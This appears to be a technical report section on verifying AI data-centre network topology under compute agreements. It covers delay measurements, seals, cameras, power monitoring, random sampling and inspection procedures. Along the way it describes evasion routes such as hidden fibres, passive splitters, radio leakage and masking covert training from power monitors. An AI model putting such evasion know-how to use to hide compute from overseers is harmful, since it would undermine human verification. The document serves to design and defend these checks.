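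Cankaya describes one kind of copper tap that would leave the cable untouched. A switch manufacturer could modify the switch's chip to copy traffic internally without adding delay. Neither timing nor reflectometry would detect this, but the copied traffic would still have to leave the switch somewhere, and port accounting might find where.

### Cameras, seals and guards

Cameras and seals can show whether anyone has touched a link since its last inspection. A camera facing a patch panel records when someone moves a cable, and a seal over an empty port breaks if someone uses the port. Frequent repairs complicate both, so it seems sensible to seal the parts that rarely need attention, such as spare ports and covered cable trays, and film the rest. The verifier can then compare the footage with the prover's maintenance log.

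Scher and Thiergart suggest such physical checks for limits on the interconnect between pods. They propose network equipment with a physical switch that allows either about 1 megabit per second or the normal 400 gigabits. Cameras and occasional random inspections would confirm the switch's position. A pod might use the fast setting once every 48 hours to load a model. Inspectors would also have to check the supply of approved slow cables, because someone could have modified them to carry data faster.

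They rate the feasibility of interconnect limits as high and estimate that development would take less than two years. They consider verification by inspection and cameras straightforward, but expect it to be harder to show that a pod contains no secret communication devices. The estimate is their judgement of the whole mechanism, not the result of a trial. It concerns links between pods, which are far fewer than the links inside them.

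Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that verification will need physical monitoring for the foreseeable future. Seals, tamper-evident cameras and components with unique physical patterns are useful, but he doubts that any of them can fully protect unguarded hardware against a rival state whose capabilities are unknown. Such a state could also practise an attack on a replica of the verifier's equipment. He therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards watch the system for as long as it operates.

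One objection to inspection is its cost, since guards have to be present day and night and opening a server takes it out of service. Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and wants to automate inspection wherever possible.

The other objection is that inspectors and cameras might reveal trade secrets. Scher and Thiergart point out that checking the cables requires no access to the most sensitive information, which is the algorithms, model weights and data. An inspector could still learn a lot from the layout of the equipment. Cankaya suggests that the prover could insist on inspection teams of people with diverse backgrounds who watch each other. The prover could perhaps store camera footage on site and give the verifier only hashes of it, as with network taps. The verifier would then ask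 to see footage only from particular times.

### Looking inside the equipment

Hidden equipment inside a switch or server can escape both port accounting and cameras. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes increasingly thorough inspections:

- *External checks*, by eye or with instruments, are quick enough to cover most of a data centre's pods.
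- *Opening a server* can reveal undeclared parts such as extra hard drives, but causes downtime.
- *X-rays* can reveal differences from a known good example. Inspectors already use them to find counterfeit electronic parts.
- *Destructive teardowns* could find equipment in the best hiding places, but the hardware is lost.

The survey leaves open whether such inspections favour the inspector or the party hiding something. Off-site teardowns may still deter cheating, because the prover can't be sure what the inspectors will miss. The survey also suggests embedding the electronics of the verifier's own devices in transparent resin with reflective particles. Auditors would record the particle pattern so that they could easily recognise a replacement.

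### Sealed enclosures and hidden channels

An enclosure around a pod greatly reduces the number of places to check. If all cables crossing the boundary have to pass through a few openings, the verifier can find external links by counting the fibres there instead of checking 2,160 cable ends inside. If the pod is declared to have an air gap, meaning no data connection to the outside, the check is simpler still, because no data cables should pass through the openings, although power cables and cooling pipes still have to.

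Data can also leave by other routes, including radio, sound, power lines, cooling water and a storage device in someone's pocket. MIRI considers optical fibre the most important route through solid objects. A fibre can be less than a millimetre thick, so the prover could hide one inside almost any solid object. In a topology check, a hidden fibre would count as an undeclared link.

Radio links could also get around interconnect limits. Scher and Thiergart note that 500 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to join a distributed training run. They suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

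MIRI accepts leaks of a few kilobits per second rather than trying to stop every leak. At 5 kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each would take more than three years. One exchange of DeepSeek-R1's gradients, the earlier example, would take 68 years. A short instruction or test result would still get through in seconds.

The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest data rate *C* of any channel:

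*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *B* is the range of frequencies available and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Limiting a range of 1 gigahertz to 1 kilobit per second requires a signal about 62 decibels weaker than the noise, or less than a millionth of its power. MIRI reports that some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels. This may not be enough by itself, because a strong transmitter's signal could start far above the noise. The proposed design therefore also produces unpredictable radio noise inside the enclosure and uses antennas to listen for signals that shouldn't be there.

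According to the survey, the parts would cost less than 1 per cent as much as the cluster, not counting guards, inspections or downtime. This estimate and the expectation that the defences would work both come from a three-week literature review, and nobody has yet tested the complete design on a cluster.

Some links may need to carry data in only one direction, for example to load a model or send records to the verifier. A one-way link, or data diode, has a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other. Cankaya points out that both parties can inspect such optical parts because they contain no logic. Two pods connected by a single one-way link couldn't exchange gradients. But ordinary network protocols rely on acknowledgements, so the link would need special software.

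### What power measurements can reveal

An undeclared accelerator uses electricity even if its cables are well hidden, so a meter on the power supply could provide evidence of it without relying on the network equipment. However, the declared accelerators' power use also varies, which could hide the extra consumption.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a declared GPU could do without its total energy use looking suspicious. They express the hidden work as a share *β* of what the GPU could do if it spent all its time on the declared kind of work. Two things limit it. The hidden work must fit within the uncertainty about the energy the declared work needs, and it must fit into the time the declared work leaves free:

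*β* = the smaller of (*s* × *h* + *b*) and *γ* × (1 − *h*)

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The term *s* × *h* is the uncertainty about the energy of the declared work, *b* is the uncertainty about idle power, and *γ* is how many times faster the hidden work can run.

These values come from measurements on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. A declared 16-bit operation needed between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the data, and a hidden 8-bit operation needed as little as 0.51. Dividing the 1.09-picojoule range by 0.51 gives an *s* of about 2.14. The idle power was uncertain by 41 watts, which makes *b* about 0.26. 8-bit work can run twice as fast as 16-bit work. The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42 per cent of capacity. Both limits then equal 1.16, so the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the GPU's declared capacity.

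This is an upper limit, and a real cheater might not reach it. In a test of actual cheating, Kimpson and colleagues ran declared work on data that took little energy to process and used the energy saved for hidden work. Total energy use matched that of an honest run, and the hidden work reached 41 per cent of capacity.

More information lowers the limit. If the verifier can repeat the declared work on its own hardware, *β* falls to 0.34. It falls to 0.071 if the hidden work also resembles the two measured pieces of a language model, and to 0.059 if the GPU is never in its coldest idle state. But if the verifier doesn't know the GPU's clock speed, *β* stays at about 1 even when the verifier repeats the work, and no method of measuring clock speed independently is ready for use.

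All the measurements used one model of GPU and its built-in energy counter, not an external meter. Kimpson and colleagues give no result for a whole facility. They also assume that the declared work took place.

These figures still suggest that a total power reading could miss an undeclared node. In the worst case, the unexplained power is about 184 watts per GPU. If all 256 accelerators in the example were A100s in that state, the total would be 47 kilowatts. Eight more A100s at their full 400 watts would need 3.2 kilowatts, plus whatever the rest of the server used. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that the verifier should meter each rack or server separately. The verifier would also have to trace the power cables, since a hidden node could have its own supply.

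The shape of the current over time may reveal more than the total energy. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of GPU supply current with a Rogowski coil, a sensor that fits around a cable, and trained a model only on permitted activity (inference and idling). The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

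This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the coil test checks what kind of work the GPU is doing, not how much. It also covers only five disguises. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 256 monitors would raise about 29 an hour. The operator could also defeat the test by secretly running training while the verifier recorded the permitted work. Kimpson found that the monitor could then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work.

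Neither study tested for undeclared accelerators. Power readings also contain almost no direct information about wiring. The optical modules at the two ends of a 400-gigabit link together use roughly 20 watts, while a server with eight H100s uses about 10 kilowatts. A passive splitter uses no power, and moving a cable from one leaf switch to another would leave the reading practically unchanged.

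## From single links to a whole cluster

A verifier who can test one link still has to decide how to check 512 or 100,000 links. Testing each one separately takes time, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that physical inspections are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The verifier can reduce the work by inferring part of the wiring from measurements between accelerators, or by testing a random sample of links.

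### Finding groups in a table of delays

Suppose the verifier measures the round-trip time between every two of the 256 accelerators in the example cluster, which gives 32,640 values. If every cable is 20 metres long and every switch takes 300 nanoseconds, the cables and switches account for the following part of each value:

| Position of the two accelerators | Number of pairs | Switches in each direction | Round trip through cables and switches |
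|---|---|---|---|
| Same node | 896 | None outside the node | None |
| Same rail, different nodes | 3,968 | 1 | 992 nanoseconds |
| Different rails, different nodes | 27,776 | 3 | 2,584 nanoseconds |

Each accelerator therefore has short delays to 31 accelerators in other nodes and long delays to 217. The 32 accelerators on a leaf all have short delays to one another, so the table shows eight groups of 32 even without the wiring plan. If someone has crossed two cables on node 7, connecting its third card to leaf 4, that card will have short delays to the wrong 31 accelerators.

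The probes have to go through each accelerator's own network card. If the software instead moves traffic to the destination's rail inside the node first, every path between nodes crosses only one switch, and the groups are much harder to detect.

Noise also matters more for a table than for a single link. With 1 microsecond of noise, 15 probes per pair are enough to separate the two kinds of path at the error rates used earlier. But at a 1 per cent error rate, about 278 pairs on different rails still appear to share a leaf. A program that joined every pair with a short delay would merge all eight rails into one group. Comparing whole rows of the table is safer, because two accelerators on the same leaf have short delays to the same 30 others, and a few wrong values hardly change that pattern.

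Alpay and Alpay used a related method inside single GPUs. They treated their table of delays as a weighted graph and calculated its Fiedler vector, which assigns similar numbers to closely connected processing units. Splitting the units by these numbers divided an H200 into two groups of 66, and reading across the divide took 31 extra clock cycles. This shows that grouping by delay works on AI hardware, but a chip has no cables or queues, and nobody was trying to disguise its layout.

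Larger clusters should produce more levels. *NetKV* (2026) models a GPU cluster in which two accelerators can share a node, a rack, a pod or only the core of the network, and each level has its own base latency.

As with a single link, a slow answer can have many causes, so long delays between two pods give a verifier only weak evidence that no short, fast path connects them.

### What the delays leave open

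The table doesn't show how many spine switches there are. The example has four spines with 64 ports each, and eight cables from each leaf to each spine. Two spines with 128 ports each, and 16 cables from each leaf to each spine, would give the same delays if the switches were equally fast. A missing cable between a leaf and a spine wouldn't change the table either, because on an idle network the probes would take one of the leaf's other 31 cables to the spines.

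The table also has no row for an undeclared accelerator. If someone plugs one into a spare switch port, the delays between the declared accelerators stay the same, so only port accounting would find it.

Locating a delay on a particular cable is a problem in network tomography, which *Network Tomography* (2007) describes as inferring unobservable characteristics of a network from measurements that are easy to make. The usual model treats a path's delay as the sum of the delays of its links. Measuring a single path can't reveal which link is slow, but comparing several overlapping paths sometimes can.

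Take nodes 7, 8 and 9 on the same leaf, with the example device on node 7's cable. In one direction, the cables and the switch take 796 nanoseconds between 7 and 8, 796 between 7 and 9, and 496 between 8 and 9. Adding the first two, subtracting the third and halving the result gives

(796 + 796 − 496) / 2 = 548 nanoseconds

for node 7's cable plus half the switch delay. The same calculation gives 248 for node 8. The difference of 300 nanoseconds is the delay of the device.

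This method can't separate node 7's cable from node 7's own network card, which adds its delay to the same paths. If each of the leaf's 32 cables had a device on it, paths within the rail would look the same as if the leaf switch were 600 nanoseconds slower. Paths across the spines would help distinguish these two cases, because they cross only one of the 32 devices but would include the full extra delay of a slower switch.

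*Link Delay Estimation via Expander Graphs* (2011) notes that end-to-end measurements may not uniquely determine the delay of each link, and studies the easier case in which only *k* links have a significant delay. A verifier could subtract the expected delays from its measurements and look for a few links with unexplained delay. This method suits cases where the prover has altered only a few links, rather than most of them.

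### Sending many flows at once

Simultaneous transfers can reveal links that delay measurements do not. If two transfers each reach 400 gigabits per second alone but only 200 each when run together, they probably share a link.

To check the capacity between leaf 3 and the spines, the verifier could have all 32 accelerators on leaf 3 send to accelerators on other rails at once. With 32 working cables to the spines, the total should be about 12.8 terabits per second. With only 24, it would fall to 9.6, or 300 gigabits per second for each accelerator, a drop that testing a single pair would not reveal.

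Poor load balancing can reduce bandwidth just as missing cables can. In the earlier test of ordinary Ethernet by Khashab and colleagues, the median pair also reached only 300 gigabits per second because the switches distributed traffic badly. The verifier therefore needs to know how well the network balances its load before attributing a shortfall to missing cables.

An experiment at a computing site in Bordeaux shows why the number of flows matters. *Efficient and reliable network tomography in heterogeneous networks using BitTorrent broadcasts* (2012) describes two groups of machines connected by one 1-gigabit link. With two machines from each group, 30 rounds of measurements gave very similar results for every pair, so they didn't reveal the link between the groups. In a larger test, software grouped the machines correctly after two rounds. The researchers had a diagram of the network,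 but the site's administrator still had to explain where the bottleneck was.

*TACCL* (2021) reports a successful test on AI servers. The researchers were designing faster collective operations for Azure servers with eight GPUs, but the documentation didn't fully explain how the GPUs and the network card were connected. The cloud's virtualisation made them all appear to be attached directly to one processor. Their profiling program worked out the real layout in three steps:

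1. It measured the delay between the network card and each of the two main processors to find which processor the card belonged to.
2. It copied data from two GPUs to a processor at the same time. Pairs that slowed each other down shared a PCIe switch.
3. It copied data from each GPU while the processor exchanged data with the network card. GPUs that slowed down shared a switch with the card.

Measurements corrected the reported layout by showing that each processor had two PCIe switches with two GPUs each, and that the network card was on one of those four switches. However, the layout was small and regular, and the cloud provider had no reason to interfere with the test.

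Spare capacity can hide missing links even in a test with many flows. *SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang et al., 2024) describes an Azure network with redundant links between the leaf switches and the next layer. In a test with 24 nodes, several pairs of nodes slowed down, but only when more than half of the redundant links on some switches had failed. A prover could have moved some of the redundant cables elsewhere without affecting the results.

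The prover can also slow a flow down deliberately, but can't send data faster than the cables can carry it. High throughput therefore proves that the capacity exists, but not that the declared cables provide all of it. The test also can't detect an undeclared cable that stays idle while the test runs.

### SuperBench and MCCL

Two systems built for AI clusters already measure many pairs of network cards or GPUs, though to check performance rather than to verify topology. SuperBench, which Microsoft had used on Azure for two years by 2024, tests equipment before customers rent it. One of its tests measures the bandwidth between every pair of network cards. *N* cards form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, but *N*/2 pairs can be tested at once, so a schedule like that of a round-robin tournament covers them all in *N* − 1 rounds.

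For the 256 accelerators in the example, the scan would need 255 rounds of 128 pairs. At an assumed 10 seconds per round, that would take about 43 minutes. With 100,000 accelerators, it would take more than 11 days.

Xiong and colleagues therefore also propose a quick scan, which takes one round for each layer of switches, however large the cluster is. In the example, the first round would pair cards on the same leaf and the second would pair cards across the spines. The scan can find a slow link in a known network, but it tests only 256 of the 32,640 pairs. It also needs the wiring plan to choose those pairs, and a verifier who is checking the plan can't assume the plan is correct.

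The full set of SuperBench tests found defects in 10.36 per cent of more than 3,000 virtual machines with eight A100 GPUs each. Most of the tests covered computing or connections inside a server. Like TopoGuard+, SuperBench learns what is normal from the results, so if there were a device on every link, it would treat the devices' effects as normal.

Ferrero and colleagues measure the throughput between GPUs without separate test traffic. Their MCCL software, described earlier as a way to find failing links, records it in a table while training runs. When they halved the bandwidth between two GPUs in different servers, the controller detected the change in 53 milliseconds.

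However, MCCL models GPUs in different nodes as if a direct link connected them, leaving out the leaf and spine switches. It also measures only pairs that exchange data. If 256 accelerators pass data around a ring in one direction, it measures 256 of the 65,280 possible sender–receiver pairs. Its readings also come from the operator's own machines.

Khashab and colleagues use the symmetry of the network in a similar way. Because their switches spread traffic evenly, all cables from one leaf to the spines should carry about the same amount, and any port that differs probably has a fault or a wrong setting. If the switch's traffic counts are accurate, this check would immediately reveal a disconnected cable, but not a device that forwards all the traffic.

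### How many links to test

If the verifier tests a random sample of *n* out of *N* declared links, and *K* of them are altered, the chance that the sample contains at least one altered link is

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance of choosing only unaltered links. The table gives the number of tests needed for a 95 per cent chance of detection, assuming that the test detects every altered link in the sample.

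| Altered links | Tests needed among 512 links | Tests needed among 100,000 links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 487 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 398 | about 77,600 |
| 4 | 270 | about 52,700 |
| 10 | 132 | about 25,900 |
| 100 | 14 | about 2,950 |

A verifier who checks a small random sample of links is likely to catch a prover who has altered many of them, but to be confident of catching a single altered link, the verifier must check almost all of them. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the same formula for data records. If each record has a 10 per cent chance of being selected, the chance of selecting at least one of fifty bad records is over 99 per cent, but if there is only one bad record, the chance of selecting it is 10 per cent.

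This is a serious weakness for topology checks, because one fast link between two pods may be enough for them to train a model together. Nuclear inspectors have an easier problem. Krieger and Burr write in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the International Atomic Energy Agency plans its samples to find at least one defective item when there are enough defects to acquire a significant quantity of nuclear material. If that takes many defective items, a small sample is enough, but the equivalent quantity for a cluster could be a single cable.

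The verifier should therefore divide the links into groups. It could test every link that leaves a pod or ends in a room with other equipment. Each link deep inside a pod matters less, so testing a sample of those may be enough.

A test that misses some alterations needs a larger sample. If the test detects an altered link with probability *d*, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

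*P* ≈ 1 − (1 − *d* × *n*/*N*)^*K*

*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) derives the same relationship for inspections that look for nuclear warheads. When the sample is a small part of the total, only the product of the detection rate and the sampling fraction matters. With 100 altered links among 100,000, a test that detects 80 per cent of alterations requires checking about 3,690 links instead of 2,950, and a test that detects half requires checking about 5,900.

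Imperfect detection matters more in the small cluster. With four altered links among 512, an 80 per cent detection rate raises the required sample from 270 links to 337. At 50 per cent, even testing every link once gives only a 94 per cent chance of finding an alteration. Repeating the test helps if the misses are random, but not if the test can't detect that kind of alteration. For example, when a timing test is used to look for a passive splitter, *d* stays practically zero however many times the test is repeated.

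The verifier can also spread the sample over time. If one of 512 links has a device on it, testing 51 random links every day gives a 95 per cent chance of finding it within 29 days. Testing without repeats would cover every link in ten days, but the prover could move the device to a link that had already been tested. Drawing a new random sample from all 512 links each day prevents this, because any link can be tested again.

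All these calculations concern declared links. A cable between two undeclared ports is not on the list, so the verifier can never select it.

### False alarms across a large cluster

At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 per link, testing 100,000 links produces about ten false alarms per round. If one link has been altered and the test finds it, only one alarm in 11 is genuine. Another advantage of sampling is that it produces fewer false alarms, an average of 0.3 for a sample of 2,950 links.

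Repeating the test after an alarm removes nearly all false alarms caused by random noise. If the second test is independent of the first, it reduces ten false alarms to an average of 0.001. But a longer replacement cable or a network card with a different clock speed will fail both tests.

### Repairs and networks that rewire themselves

In a large cluster, the wiring changes while the verifier is checking it. Ferrero and colleagues cite an estimate that, if each link between a network card and a switch lasted five years on average, the first failure among 100,000 GPUs would occur in less than half an hour. At that rate, there would be about 55 failures a day.

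If each link takes one minute to test, testing 100,000 links takes 69 days, and about 3,800 of them would fail during that time at this failure rate. Even a sample of 2,950 takes two days. The verifier therefore depends on the dated declaration and log of changes proposed earlier.

Every repair is an opportunity to insert a device, so it seems sensible for the verifier to test every link that the prover reports as repaired, and a sample of the rest. If the verifier tested only some of the repaired links, the prover could report every insertion as a repair and hope that those links weren't tested. At one link per minute, testing 55 repaired links a day takes less than an hour.

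Short interruptions are more common still. In a simulation of a cluster with about 64,000 endpoints, Khashab and colleagues assumed ten link flaps (brief losses of connection) a minute, each lasting 10 seconds, based on conservative worst-case estimates from real clusters. That is 14,400 flaps a day, too many for the verifier to investigate. But if the cluster had 64,000 links between its leaves and spines, each would flap only about once every four or five days. A link that went down 35 times a day, like the one to the device in the earlier example that the prover connects only when needed, would be very unusual.

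Failure rates also vary between sites. Xiong and colleagues found 35 times as many InfiniBand links with high error rates in tropical data centres as in data centres at higher latitudes. A verifier who applied a cool site's failure rate to a hot site would suspect an honest operator. Applying a hot site's rate to a cool site would let a dishonest operator report many invented faults without raising suspicion.

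Some networks change their links on purpose. George, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RADICAL*, connected four GPU servers through an optical switch that can send each colour of light to a different server. Ordinary network software is designed for fixed links and drops the connection when a link changes, so they added a program that holds data back during each change. Six small language-model training jobs ran on the system for more than five hours. The prototype is small, but George and colleagues note that optical circuit switches are already used in production machine-learning supercomputers.

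Software may also choose the pattern of connections. *Leaf-centric Logical Topology Design for OCS-based GPU Clusters* (2026) presents a method that calculates which groups of machines to connect, based on how much data each pair of leaf switches must exchange. If the declaration records the current pairing as a setting, as proposed earlier, that setting may change with every job.

The verifier could still check the fibres that lead to the optical switch, since these stay in place. To test a complete path, they would have to ask the prover to hold the switch in one setting and record that setting with the result. A device behind one output is on the path only in some settings, so the verifier should choose the setting at random.

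Optical switches also make splitters harder to find. In the prototype, the loss of light ranged from 3.2 to 6.8 decibels depending on the route. A 10 per cent splitter adds at most about 0.76 decibels, so the verifier would need a separate baseline for each route and colour.

### Why a small chance of detection can be enough

The verifier may not need to catch every alteration at once, which the sampling table shows is hard. A prover who can't risk being caught even once may behave honestly at much lower detection rates. Aumann and Lindell developed this idea for cryptography in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Earlier work usually assumed that a dishonest party either follows the protocol while trying to learn more than it should, or breaks the rules in any way. A covert adversary breaks the rules only if it is unlikely to be caught. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost)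 for Free*, a 2015 paper on the same model, uses the term "deterrence factor" for the fixed probability of catching a cheater.

Suppose cheating is worth *G* to the prover if it succeeds and costs *C* if the verifier discovers it. Cheating has a negative expected value if

*P* × *C* > (1 − *P*) × *G*

If the chance of detection is 95 per cent, the prover's loss from being caught only has to exceed one-nineteenth of the gain from cheating to deter it. A 10 per cent sample has a 10 per cent chance of detecting a single altered link, so the loss has to be more than nine times the gain. If the prover has to leave the device in place for a month of daily tests, the chance of detection rises to about 95 per cent.

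The argument depends on the size of *G*. A War on the Rocks article on lessons from arms control considers whether a large enough lead in AI could give a state a lasting and decisive advantage. In that case, there might be no realistic penalty large enough to deter cheating. Deterrence also fails against a prover who plans to leave the agreement soon anyway, or who expects to pass off the device as a fault.

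### Telling a fault from a violation

A link that takes 600 nanoseconds too long might contain a hidden switch, but a longer cable, a faulty network card or a wrong entry in the plan could also explain the delay. Even operators who want to find the cause often struggle. Xiong and colleagues describe cases where software reported faults in the NVLink connections inside a server, when the errors came from timeouts in the InfiniBand network between servers. In their data, 38 per cent of incidents took more than a day to resolve, and 10 per cent took more than two weeks.

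An honest prover may therefore need weeks to explain an alarm, and a dishonest one could use those weeks to finish a training run. Taking the link out of service until someone explains the alarm would remove most of this advantage, and would cause the operator little disruption if the link is between a leaf and a spine.

A procedure that the parties agree on in advance might look like this:

1. *Retest.* The verifier repeats the measurement on the isolated link. If the result is normal, they record the alarm and return the link to service.
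2. *Check the records.* They compare the result with the repair log and measure the length of the cable. A 30-metre cable in place of a 20-metre one should appear in both.
3. *Replace the cable.* An inspector installs a cable that the verifier has already examined and seals the old one in a bag. If the extra delay disappears, the cause was in the old cable or something connected to it. If it remains, the cause is in the equipment at the ends.
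4. *Inspect.* Inspectors trace the old route and open the equipment, with the prover's staff present.
5. *Escalate.* If they find undeclared equipment, or the prover refuses access, the verifier tests every link in that part of the cluster and refers the case to the political level.

Between the first alarm and the third step, the prover's staff should not be alone with the link, because they could swap the device for a genuinely faulty cable. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a severe option for the last step. If current methods can't provide sufficient assurance that AI hardware is not being used for prohibited activities, its owners must switch it off, and inspectors keep checking that it stays off.

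Several unexplained alarms together can be more informative than one. Suppose 10 per cent of the links in a cluster run between pods. If every link is equally likely to develop a fault, the chance that four unrelated faults are all on those links is 1 in 10,000. But faults can also share an innocent cause, such as a hot rack or recent work on a cable tray, so the verifier should first check whether these four do.

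The evidence also has to convince other people. *Calling Out Cheaters* notes that in the basic covert model, an honest party who detects cheating can't prove it to a third party such as a judge. It proposes a protocol that produces a certificate of cheating anyone can check. The certificate reveals nothing about the honest party's private data, and a dishonest party can't forge one. Something similar could work for a wiring plan if the prover signs every version. If two signed versions for the same hour gave different endpoints for one port, they would prove that at least one was false.

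A delay measurement can't provide such proof, because the prover can claim that the verifier's instrument was faulty or that the verifier invented the result. Instruments from both parties on the same link would help, but a sealed cable with a switch in the middle would be better.

Nuclear test-ban negotiators faced a similar problem in 1963. As War on the Rocks recounts, seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. For a cluster, the retest and the records should resolve most alarms before anyone enters the building, so the parties might agree on a small number of full inspections. They would also need a rule for alarms that occur after the verifier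 has used all its inspections.

### Keeping the wiring plan confidential

The plan itself may be secret. War on the Rocks includes chip interconnections in the information a monitor might ask for, and warns that such information could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. The repair log would also be sensitive, because patterns of outages could reveal how reliable the state's computing is.

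A prover could commit to the plan while keeping most of it private. They would add a long random number to each of the 512 rows, so that nobody could guess the contents, and give the verifier a hash of each result. The verifier would then pick rows at random, and the prover would reveal only those. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* describes the share of items revealed as a policy choice that trades privacy against assurance.

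Checking only a sample of rows does little to keep a small cluster's plan secret. A 95 per cent chance of detecting a change to four links requires revealing 270 rows, more than half the plan, and the pattern is so regular that a few dozen rows would probably be enough to guess the rest. Port accounting also needs every row, because two hidden rows could use the same port. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data, could in principle show that every port appears exactly once, but someone would still have to compare the ports in the proof with the ports in the room.

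The draft treaty suggests a more practical compromise, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at more sensitive sites. For example, the verifier's instruments could compare each result with the plan on site and send out only a pass or a fail. The exact delays would stay in the building because they reveal cable lengths and therefore something about the layout of the hall. But the verifier would need those delays to investigate a failed test, so the prover would have to store them, give the verifier a hash of them beforehand, and agree in advance when to hand them over.
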